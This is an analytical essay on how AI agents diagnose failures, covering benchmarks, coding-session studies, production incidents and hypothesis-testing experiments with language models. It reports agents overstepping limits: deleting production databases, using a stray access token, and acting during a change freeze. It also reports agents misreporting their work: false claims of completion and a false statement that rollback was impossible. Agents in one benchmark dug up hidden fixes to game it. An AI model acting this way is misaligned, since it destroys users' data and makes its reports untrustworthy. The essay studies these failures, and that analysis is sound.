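Someone who reads a trace to judge whether an agent explained a failure correctly often doesn't know the real cause. Benchmark builders avoid this problem by starting from failures whose causes they know. They give an agent the symptoms and tools for investigating, withhold the cause, and compare the agent's answer with it.

Some benchmark builders collect old bugs and work out each cause from the change that fixed it. These failures are real, but people have to judge which of the changed lines caused them. Other builders plant a fault in a working system, so they know the cause for certain, but the fault can be unrealistic. For example, a tool that deliberately slows a network leaves no faulty setting or line of code for the agent to find.

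### Real bugs with a hidden fix

*DISTDEBUG-BENCH* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 120 bugs from 11 distributed systems, which are programs that run on many machines at once. The agent gets the original bug report, any attached logs, and the code from before the fix, and has to list the blocks of code that caused the failure. For each bug, three people independently worked out the correct blocks from the fix and then settled their differences. A typical block is only four lines long.

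In early runs, agents searched the repository's history and found the later fix, which was meant to be hidden. A scan for the bugs' original ID numbers flagged 102 of GPT-5.4's 360 attempts. After the researchers deleted the later history, the scan flagged only 4 of 360. The researchers discarded the flagged attempts and ran them again.

Jiang and colleagues tested 17 combinations of model and scaffold, with three attempts at each bug. Their main score is the share of a bug's causal blocks that an agent's answer includes. Extra guesses don't lower this score, so an agent can do well by listing several possible causes without finding out which one is responsible. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.8%, which is effectively a tie. Astra named 3.3 blocks per diagnosis, although the average bug has 1.8 causal blocks, and on average 46% of the blocks it named were correct.

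Astra did much better when the bug report named the faulty code. Among bugs without a usable stack trace (a list of the functions that were running when the program failed), it reached 94.8% of the causal blocks when the report named a faulty function, and 65.6% when the report named no faulty function, class or file. Jiang and colleagues take such drops as a sign that agents have limited ability to revise their early hypotheses. A simpler explanation is that a report naming the function already contains most of the answer, so the agent only has to search for the name. The two groups also contain different bugs, 16 in one and 42 in the other, and the second may be harder for other reasons.

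### Tunnel vision in ZooKeeper

Jiang and colleagues use "tunnel vision" to mean committing early to a plausible local explanation and rarely recovering if it is wrong. Their main example is a bug in ZooKeeper, a program that keeps several servers in agreement about shared data. The servers elect a leader, and a majority of them, called a quorum, must accept each change. Every server holds the data in memory and writes changes to a log on disk.

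The bug report, ZooKeeper-2845, describes three servers that end up disagreeing:

1. The leader, C, writes a change to its log.
2. A and B restart before they receive the change, and form a new quorum without it.
3. C restarts later and replays the change from its log.
4. C now holds data that A and B lack.

The report is mostly about quorums and leader election, and ZooKeeper has a code folder called "quorum". Many agents looked there first. But the main fault was in a file outside that folder, in the function that shuts a server down. Programmers had changed ZooKeeper to keep a server's in-memory database through a restart so that elections would be faster. The data in memory could then differ from the log.

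GPT-5.3-Codex began both of its attempts by searching for code that retained the database. In one, it then read the code that synchronises servers and blamed synchronisation. In the other, it also searched for "clear" and "shutdown", opened the shutdown function and found the fault.

The example is not entirely clear-cut. Jiang and colleagues describe the shutdown function as the cause, but their answer key also lists a second faulty block inside the quorum folder, so an agent that stayed in that folder could have found part of the answer. The agents could also read in the report's title that the problem comes from retaining the database, so they already had much of the explanation and mainly had to find the code behind it.

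An engineer could test the explanation by making the shutdown function discard the database and then repeating the four steps. If the servers still disagreed, the explanation would probably be wrong. The agents had little chance to run such a test because they were instructed not to modify the source code and to avoid long tests and networked services. The benchmark therefore mostly measures how well agents choose what to read.

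That choice can still determine which evidence an agent sees. When diagnosing another ZooKeeper bug, an agent running Tencent's Hunyuan3 searched the servers' logs for messages about elections and blamed the way servers deliver messages to one another. In a second attempt, the same model searched the same logs for errors and exceptions and found the faulty function. The first search was unlikely to turn up evidence against the election theory because it returned only lines about elections.

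### Do agents rarely change their minds?

To support the claim that agents seldom revise, Jiang and colleagues counted cases of "late recovery", in which a run's final diagnosis includes neither of the first two source files the agent opened. They found 26 in 124 runs, and only 9 among the 80 successful runs.

| | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis includes one of the first two files opened | 71 | 27 |
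| Diagnosis includes neither ("late recovery") | 9 | 17 |

These numbers don't show that agents rarely revise. The 71 successful runs in the top row count as runs without recovery, but an agent that opens the right file at the start has nothing to recover from. "Recovery" is also an odd name for the bottom row, because in 17 of its 26 runs the agent moved on from the first files it opened and still got the answer wrong.

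The best support for tunnel vision is that in 27 failed runs, 61% of the failures, the diagnosis included a file the agent had opened at the start. But the order in which an agent opened files is a poor guide to what it thought. It might have considered five explanations within one file, or read 20 other files and come back. Also, 103 of the 124 runs used a scaffold called OpenCode, and the paper reports no OpenCode runs of Astra or Opus 5.5, so the count is weak evidence about the strongest models.

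Jiang and colleagues also read 20 of GPT-5.4's diagnoses from this benchmark that had scored zero because they reached none of the causal blocks. In 9 the hypothesis was wrong and in 7 the explanation was incomplete, so most of these zero scores reflected real mistakes about the cause. In the other 4, the agent had explained the failure properly but blamed a different point in the chain of events. If the best of three attempts counted for each bug, Opus 5.5's score would rise from 71.8% to 78.4%, so it sometimes found a cause that it missed on another try. Astra's would rise by only 3.8 points, which suggests that it tended to miss the same bugs every time.

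### Right answers without the evidence

An agent can also name the right cause without having checked it, which a benchmark can detect only if it records the evidence the agent collected. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) built *Cloud-OpsBench* by planting faults in two demonstration applications, a shop called OnlineBoutique and a larger booking system called TrainTicket. Both ran on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across a group of machines. The benchmark has 754 cases and 57 types of fault.

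The researchers planted each fault in a live system, confirmed that it had the intended effect, and saved what 12 diagnostic tools would return. An agent can ask for logs, settings or connection checks in any order and gets the saved responses, so every agent investigates the same incident. At the end, the agent has to pick the faulty component and the type of fault from lists of allowed answers.

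For each case, Wang and colleagues also drew up an evidence graph, which sets out the facts an agent should observe before it can justify its answer. One case concerns a service that converts currencies. In Kubernetes, a service sends requests to running copies of a program, called pods, and finds them by their labels. Here the service was looking for a label that none of the pods had. The graph contains four facts:

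- **M1:** the service has no pods to send requests to.
- **M2:** the service looks for pods labelled "env=production".
- **M3:** the pods don't have that label.
- **M4:** the application's configuration file shows both the label that the service wants and the labels that the pods have.

The evidence is complete if the agent has observed

> M1 and (M4 or (M2 and M3))

An agent can complete the graph by reading the configuration file or by looking up the service and the pods separately. If it sees M1 and M2 but never looks at the pods, it gets partial credit of 0.75, and its evidence counts as incomplete even if its answer is right.

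GPT-5 named the right cause in 68% of cases on both OnlineBoutique and TrainTicket. It hadn't collected the required evidence for about half of those correct answers on OnlineBoutique and a somewhat smaller share on TrainTicket.

| GPT-5's result | OnlineBoutique | TrainTicket |
|---|---|---|
| Right cause, complete evidence | about 35% | about 39% |
| Right cause, incomplete evidence | 33.1% | 29.4% |
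| Wrong cause, complete evidence | 3.9% | 1.5% |
| Wrong cause, incomplete evidence | about 28% | about 30% |

GPT-5 could take 20 steps on OnlineBoutique but used fewer than six on average, so it usually stopped before it had to. In one case Wang and colleagues describe, the agent saw that the slowest requests to a product catalogue now took about four seconds instead of two milliseconds. It reported that someone had put an artificial delay in the code. That was correct, since the code contained an instruction to wait three seconds, but the agent had never opened the code, and a slow network or an overloaded processor can also delay requests.

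Incomplete evidence isn't always so serious. Wang and colleagues read 100 runs, from three models, in which the answer was right but the evidence was incomplete. In 73 of them, the agent found an informative error message and stopped without tracing it back to the faulty setting or component. If only one of the possible faults produces that message, it rules out the others and the agent had good grounds for its answer, though an engineer would still need to find the exact setting before fixing it. In another 22 runs, the agent's evidence couldn't rule out rival explanations. In the last 5, the agent justified its answer in a way the graph didn't include.

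The 22 runs are the clearest cases of an untested explanation that happened to be right. If GPT-5 had the same proportion of such runs, they would make up about 7% of its cases, far below the headline figures of 33.1% and 29.4%. This estimate is rough because the sample pooled three models.

A complete graph doesn't prove good reasoning either, because it records the evidence an agent collected, not how the agent interpreted it. A small model, Qwen3-14B, collected all the required evidence and still named the wrong cause in 21.7% of OnlineBoutique cases. Agents can also produce misleading evidence themselves. In some runs, an agent tested a connection using the wrong port number and treated the resulting failure as a symptom of the fault. Duhem's point about background assumptions applies here, since the agent could learn about the service from this test only if the port number was right.

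How often agents collected the evidence depended on the scaffold as well as the model. With a simple loop of reasoning and tool use, GLM-5.1 gathered complete evidence in 38% of TrainTicket cases. With the scaffold from OpenAI's Codex, it did so in 81%, and its accuracy rose from 55% to 67%, but it used about 60% more text per case. Newer models have since overtaken those that Wang and colleagues tested, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so the rates for current agents may be quite different.

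### The reasoning behind wrong diagnoses

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) looked for reasoning errors in agents that diagnose planted failures. The researchers tested six open models, released in 2024 and 2025, on 300 faults from two online applications. The 48,000 trials took 228 days of computing time. Each model got a list of alerts and had to give three hypotheses in order of likelihood. In some trials the model received a full description of the system at the start, and in others it explored the system with tools.

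The models did badly. At best, their first hypothesis named both the correct component and the correct type of fault in 31% of cases on one application and 3.5% on the other. Exploring with tools rarely made the hypotheses more accurate. The models could use the tools only to look up components, their alerts and their connections, not to run new checks on the system.

From a sample of traces, the researchers drew up a list of 16 reasoning failures in three groups:

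- Procedural failures concern the way an agent runs its investigation. It may repeat the same plan, or keep a belief that later evidence contradicts.
- Diagnostic failures come from misunderstanding the system, for example by blaming the component that reported a symptom instead of the one that caused it.
- General failures include inventing evidence, getting the order of events wrong, and fixating on one hypothesis.

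GPT-5 then labelled 3,073 traces using this list. Two of the researchers checked 30 of them, and Cohen's kappa was 0.92. The average trace contained about five kinds of failure, and the most common were claims about a single hypothesis that the evidence didn't support.

Four failures were most clearly associated with wrong answers: fixating on one hypothesis, repeating steps without progress, choosing evidence arbitrarily, and failing to update a belief. When one of these was present, the model was at least 45% less likely to be right. This is consistent with premature commitment causing wrong diagnoses but doesn't prove it, because a confusing case could cause both the fixation and the wrong answer.

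Relying on weak evidence and blaming the component that showed the symptom were both associated with more correct answers. Riddell and colleagues attribute this to the requirement that models give three hypotheses. A trial counted as correct if any of the three was right, and as having a failure if any of the three showed it. A model that already had the right cause still had to come up with two more, and these were often poorly supported. Asking an agent for several explanations doesn't guarantee that it will find several good ones. Chamberlin asked investigators to develop the tenable hypotheses rather than a set number.

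The models often became more accurate when the researchers removed alerts about calls between services. These alerts were numerous and noisy, and the models tended to follow the calls and ignore other connections, such as two programs sharing a machine.

### Scoring an explanation by its wording

Benchmarks that accept free-text explanations need a way to judge whether an explanation means the same as the true cause. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) collects 950 incident reports that Microsoft, Google, GitHub and Atlassian published about their own services. A model without tools reads a summary of what customers experienced and writes a likely cause. A program scores the answer by how closely it resembles the company's own account.

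One of these scores, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, even if other words come between them. Suppose the true account of the failed export is "the export failed because the deploy shortened a timeout". Two answers, also nine words long, score as follows.

| Answer | Correct? | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| "the export failed because the network dropped a connection" | No | 0.67 |
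| "a new release cut how long the job waits" | Yes | 0.11 |

The wrong answer shares six words with the true account, in the same order. The right answer shares only "a" and "the", and only one of them counts because they appear in the opposite order. Tran and colleagues warn that an answer can score highly and still misidentify the cause. They also use BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meanings and so handles paraphrase better. But it barely separated the models, whose average scores for their top answers were all between about 77 and 82 out of 100. On a third score, METEOR, models with only 8 billion parameters beat both GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 on four of the five sets of incidents. METEOR probably measures something other than skill at diagnosis, though the small models may really be better at it.

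In many of these incidents, nobody could work out the cause from the summary. According to one report, Gmail delivered messages late around the world for about an hour. The cause was a configuration change, but a hardware fault could have looked the same to customers. A model that names the right cause here has made a good guess that it has no way to test.

Using another language model as a judge would avoid the problem with word overlap, but Tran and colleagues decided against it, partly because such judges are inconsistent and may favour their own answers. Jiang and colleagues' results give some support to the worry about consistency. They asked two models to identify which of the causal blocks that agents had apparently missed were in fact located correctly. Opus 5.5 accepted 5.6% of these blocks and Astra accepted 16.3%.

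### From diagnosis to repair

These benchmarks can show that an agent's explanation was wrong, and Cloud-OpsBench can also show that a right one lacked evidence. None of the four lets an agent act on its answer. Tran and colleagues also asked their models how to fix each incident, but scored those plans by their wording too. A wrong answer is penalized equally whether it would have led to a harmless restart or to a rollback that deleted customers' data. An agent also gains nothing by admitting that it doesn't know yet. Cloud-OpsBench counts a missing answer as wrong, so an agent that runs out of ideas can only improve its score by guessing.

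Jiang and colleagues ran a small trial of how a diagnosis affects the repair that follows. They took six bugs for which GPT-5.4 had produced both a good diagnosis and a bad one, and asked an agent to repair each bug with the good diagnosis, the bad one or none. In 18 attempts per condition, the agent edited the faulty code 9 times with the good diagnosis, twice with no diagnosis and never with the bad one. Attempts with the bad diagnosis were also cheaper than those with no diagnosis ($1.54 against $2.02 on average), so the agent did less work. The difference between 2 and 0 could easily be chance, and editing the faulty code doesn't necessarily fix it. Still, nothing in the results suggests that the agent noticed the diagnosis was bad and recovered from it.

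SREGym, a 2026 benchmark for agents that look after running services, tests repair as well as diagnosis. The agent works on a live system with a planted fault, so its actions have real effects. Wang and colleagues point out that in live benchmarks of this kind, the same fault can be mild in one run and severe in the next, which makes agents harder to compare. They also note that the scores mainly measure outcomes, so an agent that guessed the cause correctly and restarted the service without checking anything could get full marks for both diagnosis and repair.

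## Reports from agents in real use

When an agent works on a user's own project, there is no answer key, and the first sign of a wrong explanation is often the user's objection. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 coding sessions for such objections. They took 14,789 from chat histories that developers had saved with the tool SpecStory and published alongside their code. The other 5,785 came from SWE-chat, a collection from developers who had agreed to public logging. The sessions date from September 2024 to April 2026, and the agents include Cursor, Claude Code and Codex.

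### What developers objected to

The researchers had GPT-5.4 read the sessions in three passes:

1. It extracted episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer had asked for or meant, and the developer pushed back. This gave 29,896 candidates.
2. It checked whether the quotations in each record supported the complaint, and rejected nearly half. That left 16,118 episodes.
3. It labelled each remaining episode with what had gone wrong, why, how much damage followed and whether anyone fixed it.

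Two experts reviewed 200 of the surviving episodes and judged 93% of them genuine. Four of the labels bear on untested explanations.

| Label | What it means | Share of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate self-reporting | The agent misstated the status of its own work | 22.58% |
| Wrong project diagnosis | The agent misread the code, the system or a technical problem | 11.56% |
| Premature action (a cause) | The agent acted before it had gathered enough information about the project | 11.11% |
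| Cannot determine (a cause) | The log shows the failure but not the reason for it | 26.85% |

Premature commitment is most visible in episodes where an agent acted too early and made a wrong diagnosis. Premature action was the most common cause of wrong diagnoses, at 41%, and these cases make up roughly 5% of all episodes. Tang and colleagues describe these agents as settling too quickly on a plausible reading of the project and carrying on as if they had confirmed it.

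The premature action label also covers mistakes that don't involve explaining a failure. In one episode, a developer asked for more tests, and the agent wrote one that expected a function to return 1961 when it returned 1936. Reading the function first would have prevented this.

Inaccurate self-reports concern finished work rather than explanations, but agents often make them without the same kind of check. One developer asked an agent to verify again, item by item, that a task was complete. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place and the feature worked. The developer then tried to add an extra IP address and got an error. The database had no column to store it in, which the agent could have discovered by using the feature once.

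### How far to trust the labels

The cause labels are the least reliable part of the study. GPT-5.4 assigned them from a short summary and a few quoted messages, without rereading the session. When two researchers labelled 100 episodes by hand, they agreed on the cause in 65% of them, and the model matched their final labels in 72%. The logs often leave out the agent's tool calls, so an agent that read the right file can look as if it never checked. The second pass removed many complaints for that reason.

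A case involving Netlify, a web hosting service, shows how hard it is to judge a diagnosis from a chat log. A developer pasted in build errors that named particular source files. The agent answered that those files didn't exist in the current project and blamed out-of-date settings at Netlify. The developer ran the build again and got the same errors, so Tang and colleagues conclude that the agent was wrong. It probably was, but out-of-date settings would also have caused the same errors again unless the developer had cleared them between builds, and the quoted messages don't show that. Searching the code that Netlify was building for one of the file names would have settled the question in seconds.

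None of these percentages is a failure rate, because an episode was counted only if a developer complained in writing. If an agent guessed the cause without checking and happened to be right, nobody complained. The same selection affects the finding that agents rarely corrected themselves. The agent fixed the problem unprompted in only 3% of the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, but if an agent caught its mistake before the developer noticed, there was usually no complaint to count.

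Over time, developers objected less often per message. Wrong diagnoses made up a shrinking share of their objections, and inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share. This growth was not statistically significant when code-editor agents and command-line agents were analyzed separately, so part of it may come from developers moving to the command line.

In 90.5% of episodes, the developer lost only time or trust, and in 8.4% the agent did damage that was easy to undo. Eleven episodes involved damage that was hard to undo.

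### Deleted databases

*How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by alexeyondata, who runs an online course platform, describes an accident of that rarer kind from February 2026. The agent was Claude Code, and it was using Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and keeps a list of them in a "state file". The accident happened in four steps:

1. The operator had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without the list, Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and started to build a second copy.
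2. The operator noticed, stopped it, and told the agent to find and delete only the duplicates.
3. Meanwhile the operator copied the old Terraform folder across and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked it, which replaced the current state file with the old one. The operator didn't notice.
4. The agent gave up on removing the duplicates individually and ran "terraform destroy", which deletes everything in the state file. That now meant the production system.

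Before running the command, the agent said that Terraform had created the resources, so "destroying them through Terraform would be cleaner and simpler". That was true of how the resources were created, but Terraform had also created the production database, so the same reasoning applied to a resource that had to be kept. Listing the resources in the Terraform state file or previewing the deletion would have shown the production database among the items to be deleted.

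The operator read the agent's reason, found it logical and let the command run. The command deleted two and a half years of coursework along with the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a copy that the operator couldn't see and restored it 24 hours later. The operator accepts the blame and says the agent had advised against putting the two projects in one Terraform setup.

This case is unusually informative because the agent stated its reason before it acted. The record is weaker for the deletion at PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that in April 2026 a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 encountered a credential mismatch while working in staging, the company's test environment. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage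 volume at Railway, the hosting company. The volume held the production database. The obvious check was to look up which environment used the volume.

Crane's customers were missing three months of reservations that Saturday as people arrived to collect their cars. Abdelwahab reports in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the company later recovered the data. Someone deleting the volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it, but the interface the agent used deleted it immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to that interface.

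Neither account quotes what the agent wrote before the deletion. When Crane later asked the agent why it had deleted the data, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this reply a confession, but it may be confabulation, so it is also an untested explanation. Abdelwahab's statement that the agent decided deletion was a reasonable step is untested too. The agent took a damaging action without an adequate check, but how it explained the mismatch remains unknown.

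The same caution applies to Replit, a coding service whose agent deleted a live database in July 2025 during a freeze on changes. Nolan (2025) reports that the agent, when questioned, said it had panicked at empty query results. A mistake after the deletion is better supported. LatestLY reproduces posts in which the user, Jason Lemkin, wrote that Replit (he seems to mean the agent) had told him a rollback was impossible because every version of the database was gone. Trying the rollback was the available check, and it worked. A user who took the first answer as final might have abandoned data that still existed.

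Smaller losses can follow the same pattern. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* records a user's report that Google's Gemini CLI failed to create a folder, then moved files as if the folder existed. Each file overwrote the one before it, so only the last survived. Some move commands treat the name of a missing folder as a new file name, which would explain the loss. Listing the folder's contents before the first move would have revealed the problem.

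People write up these cases because something went badly wrong, and they rarely report a wrong guess that wasted three minutes. Incident reports are therefore good evidence that the fault occurs and of the harm it can do, but they reveal almost nothing about how often it occurs.

### Agents that investigate and leave the decision to an engineer

Companies that sell agents have the opposite reason to publish. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, August 2026) describes how the team behind Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, uses Kiro to investigate the team's own alarms. Somarouthu is a developer on the team and wrote the post for the product's blog.

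Somarouthu's main example is an alarm that went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning because a model's responses were stalling partway through. Within 14 minutes, the agent had posted a diagnosis with its evidence and a recommended next step. He writes that the agent had ruled out every competing hypothesis, but its diagnosis still listed two possible causes, a production bug or capacity scaling. Leaving both open was probably the best thing about the report, because they called for different actions and the agent left the choice to the engineer on duty.

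In a second case, an alarm looked like a shortage of capacity across a whole model. Such a shortage should have caused errors in all the groups of servers that ran the model. The agent tested this by matching each error to the servers that had handled the request, and found that 96.5% of the errors came from two groups. It then checked a narrower explanation, that the groups had uneven quotas, and this exposed a bug in a system that Kiro depends on.

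Several features of the scaffold help here. Each claim the agent posts links to the query that produced it, so an engineer can see what the agent observed. When a judgment is unclear, the scaffold sends the question to models from three companies and treats disagreement as a reason to gather more evidence. The agent only reads information in 96.9% of its tool calls, and its access to the team's cloud accounts is read-only. This makes damage less likely, but it doesn't show whether the diagnoses are right. An engineer also has to run any test that would change the system, since a read-only agent can't.

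The agent also draws on years of internal guides and past investigations, which can be wrong or out of date. Amazon has acknowledged an outage on its shopping site in which an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Fortune (2026) cites a Financial Times report that an internal document initially attributed a wider pattern of incidents to AI-assisted changes, which Amazon disputes. Somarouthu's team has the agent correct documents that led it to wrong conclusions and feeds engineers' corrections into every later session, though he admits that this learning loop has also failed.

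Anthropic's *Claude on call* gives a similar account of Claude as first responder when the company's system for building and testing code breaks. When about 44 tests stopped running, Claude traced the problem to a setting someone had switched on that morning, and an engineer had it switched back. Claude then confirmed that the rules telling the system to skip those tests were gone. This was a better check than seeing the tests run again, because a restart or a lucky recovery would be unlikely to remove the rules.

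Claude also keeps a file of lessons from past incidents. One entry concerns the engineer, who had assumed something from a settings file before looking at the measurements: "Config tells you what could go wrong; metrics tell you what did." Claude posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. Anthropic doesn't report how often that analysis is correct, and says only that Claude doesn't always get it right the first time. In the conference talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026), another Anthropic engineer, says AI is superhuman at reading logs but still struggles to tell causation from correlation when looking for a root cause.

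### Should agents also make the repair?

Tane (2026) argues in *On-Call Is Now Theatre* that an agent that stops at a diagnosis is doing half the job. He says companies built their whole system of alarms and rotas around the scarcity of human attention. Because an agent can easily investigate every small irregularity, he thinks it should respond first, pursue several hypotheses in parallel, fix what it can and call a person only for something new. Tane is building a company on this idea.

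Hochstein (2026) replied the next day in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*. He expects agents to handle many incidents well, but he worries about complex ones in which they attempt a repair, make things worse and keep trying. The people who eventually join would then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents had done since. This is a prediction, and his main evidence is a security incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face in which agents pursued their goals by unexpected means rather than misdiagnosing a fault.

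Who is right depends on whether an agent can recognise that it doesn't know the cause. Tane's plan works only if it can, since the agent decides when to call someone. But an agent that has committed to a wrong explanation has no reason to call, and in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, agents named causes without the evidence to support them. Tane also writes that "the only valid output of an investigation is a diff", meaning a proposed change to the code. Under that rule, the Kiro agent could not have stopped at two possible causes and left the choice to an engineer.

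Tane suggests a trial that any team could run. For two weeks, an agent posts its findings on the team's noisiest alert, the one everybody dismisses, before any engineer looks, and the team counts how often the engineers reach a different conclusion. This trial would make the agent look better than it is. Most such alerts are false alarms, so an agent that always reported "nothing wrong" would do well, and engineers who read its explanation first may adopt it. A team would learn more by including alerts that turned out to be real faults and having engineers write down their own diagnosis before they see the agent's.

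## Rule-discovery experiments on seeking disproof

An incident report can show that an agent acted on an unchecked explanation, but it rarely shows which checks the agent could have run. Psychologists have long used a small game in which an observer sees every guess and test, and researchers now use it with language models.

### Three numbers and a hidden rule

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule he had in mind. To find the rule, each student wrote down three more numbers and a reason for choosing them, and Wason said whether the numbers fitted. Students could try as many triples as they liked, and he asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order of magnitude". One 19-year-old student's attempt went like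 this.

| Triples she tried | Answer | Rule she then announced | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 10 12; 14 16 18; 20 22 24; 1 3 5 | All fit | Add two each time | Wrong |
| 2 6 10; 1 50 99 | Both fit | The middle number is the average of the other two | Wrong |
| 3 10 17; 0 3 6 | Both fit | Neighbouring numbers differ by the same amount | Wrong |
| 12 8 4 | Doesn't fit | Add the same number each time | Wrong |
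| 1 4 9 | Fits | Any three numbers in order of magnitude | Right |

Her first four triples all went up by two, so they fit both "add two" and "increasing". The last triple, 1 4 9, breaks all four of her wrong rules, so she could have ruled them all out at once by trying it first.

Six students got the rule right at their first announcement, 22 got it wrong, and one never announced a rule. The six had tried 8 triples on average before announcing, and the 22 had tried 3.7. For each reason a student gave, Wason also counted how many triples were incompatible with it and how many were compatible, starting with the triple it accompanied and including every later one. The ratio of incompatible to compatible triples averaged 1.79 for the six and 0.24 for the 22.

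Part of that gap comes from the way Wason counted. A triple nearly always fits its own reason, but a longer game has more later triples that can conflict with earlier reasons, so students who kept trying ideas got a higher ratio. They could do so without attempting a disproof. One successful student gave "even numbers ascending" as a reason, then moved on to "ascending numbers" and tried 1 17 23, which counts as incompatible with the earlier reason.

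Wason thought the results showed that students were unwilling to try to refute their own ideas, as Popper asked scientists to do. Students didn't always give up a rule after being told it was wrong. In 16 of 31 cases, the next triple a student tried still fitted the rule Wason had just rejected, and three students announced the same rule again in different words.

### When a confirming test can refute

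Psychologists later called this pattern confirmation bias. Klayman and Ha (1987) replied in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* that trying examples that fit your guess is not the same as avoiding disproof. They distinguish positive tests, which use examples you expect to fit the rule, from negative tests, which use examples you expect not to fit. Which kind of test can refute a guess depends on how the guess overlaps with the true rule.

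| True rule | The guess is | Positive test | Negative test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | Too narrow | 1 3 5 fits, as every positive test will | 2 4 7 fits, which refutes the guess |
| Consecutive even numbers | Too broad | 1 3 5 doesn't fit, which refutes the guess | 2 4 7 doesn't fit, and no negative test will |
| Three even numbers | Partly right | 1 3 5 doesn't fit, which refutes the guess | 4 6 2 fits, which refutes the guess |

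Wason designed his game to match the first row, where only negative tests can expose the mistake. Outside the laboratory, people usually can't know which row applies. Klayman and Ha show that positive tests are often the better choice when the thing to be explained is rare.

For example, suppose that 100 of a company's 1,000 jobs fail, and an agent guesses that the failing jobs are the ones that use a certain setting. 100 jobs use it, and 60 of those fail. The guess is wrong about the 40 jobs that use the setting and run normally, and about the 40 failures among the 900 jobs that don't use it. Picking a job with the setting exposes the mistake 40% of the time, and picking one without it only about 4% of the time. Cases that fit the guess are more likely to expose a mistake whenever the guess covers about as many cases as the truth and both cover less than half of all cases. In Wason's game,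 the guess covered far too few cases, since about one triple in six is increasing but hardly any go up by exactly two.

For the failed export, running the job with the shortened timeout is a positive test of the timeout explanation, because it shows whether the short timeout is enough to make the job fail. Running it with the old timeout is a negative test, because it shows whether the job fails without the short timeout. The agent needs both tests, so a rule such as "always try to disprove your guess" doesn't by itself determine which to run first.

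### Language models play the number game

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on a version of Wason's game. The paper counts them as eleven because it tested three Qwen3 models both with and without extended reasoning.

The researchers used 16 hidden rules in four groups of four. Each starting triple fitted all four rules in its group. For instance, –9, 55, –71 fits "all odd", "the middle number is the largest", "mixed signs" and "at least one multiple of 3". Each group had five starting triples, and the model played each triple once with every rule in the group, for a total of 80 episodes. In each episode the model alternated between stating a guess and testing a triple, for up to 45 turns. It succeeded if any of its guesses was right.

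To classify the tests, another model turned each guess into a short Python function, and the researchers ran the function on the triple that the player tested next. If the player guessed "the second and third numbers are equal", the triple 2, 4, 4 was compatible and 2, 4, 6 was incompatible. They then added up the tests from all the episodes, leaving out those that came after a correct guess:

> I:C = number of incompatible tests ÷ number of compatible tests

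A ratio of 1 means the model tried triples that broke its guess as often as triples that fitted it. Every model scored below 1 with the plain prompt. The ratio can't be compared with Wason's figures, because he checked each reason against all later triples, while this method checks each guess against only the next one.

Jhaveri and colleagues also tried two prompts adapted from experiments on people. With Think-in-Opposites, they told the model to pick a feature of the example and test a triple with the opposite feature. With Dual-Goal, they used the label "DAX" for triples that fit the rule and "MED" for all others, and asked the model to find a rule for each.

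| Model | Extended reasoning | I:C, plain prompt | Success, plain prompt | Success, Think-in-Opposites | Success, Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 0.35 | 6% | 6% | 8% |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 0.15 | 21% | 36% | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | Off | 0.72 | 23% | 29% | 13% |
| Qwen3-14B | On | 0.19 | 34% | 48% | 58% |
| Qwen3-32B | Off | 0.50 | 33% | 36% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B | On | 0.14 | 41% | 61% | 60% |
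| Llama-3.3-70B | Off | 0.37 | 21% | 38% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | Off | 0.25 | 11% | 16% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-70B | On | 0.32 | 35% | 46% | 50% |
| QwQ-32B | On | 0.36 | 50% | 59% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | On | 0.66 | 73% | 78% | 78% |

The prompts raised average success from 42% to 56% in the paper's headline result, but those averages match only the six rows with extended reasoning. In the other five rows, Think-in-Opposites raised the average from about 19% to 25%, and Dual-Goal lowered it to about 13%. Dual-Goal lowered success most for Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B with reasoning off. Whenever Qwen3-32B succeeded under that prompt, its first guess was correct, so its tests contributed nothing to those successes.

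### Is the ratio what matters?

Models with higher ratios tended to succeed more often, but several results suggest that more disconfirming tests are only part of the reason. Extended reasoning raised the success of all three Qwen3 models, even though their ratios fell sharply. With Think-in-Opposites, QwQ-32B's success rose by nine points while its ratio hardly changed, from 0.36 to 0.37. Klayman and Ha describe an earlier experiment in which people given the DAX and MED labels used fewer negative tests than usual but solved the game more often, because they treated DAX and MED as two rules and ran positive tests of each.

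The ratio also gives all incompatible tests equal weight, whether or not they could refute the guess. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge Klayman and Ha's argument but say their hidden rules are generally broad. Some are narrow, though, such as "all end with 1". A player who guesses "all odd" when the rule is "all end with 1" can find the mistake by testing 3, 5, 7, which counts as a confirming test.

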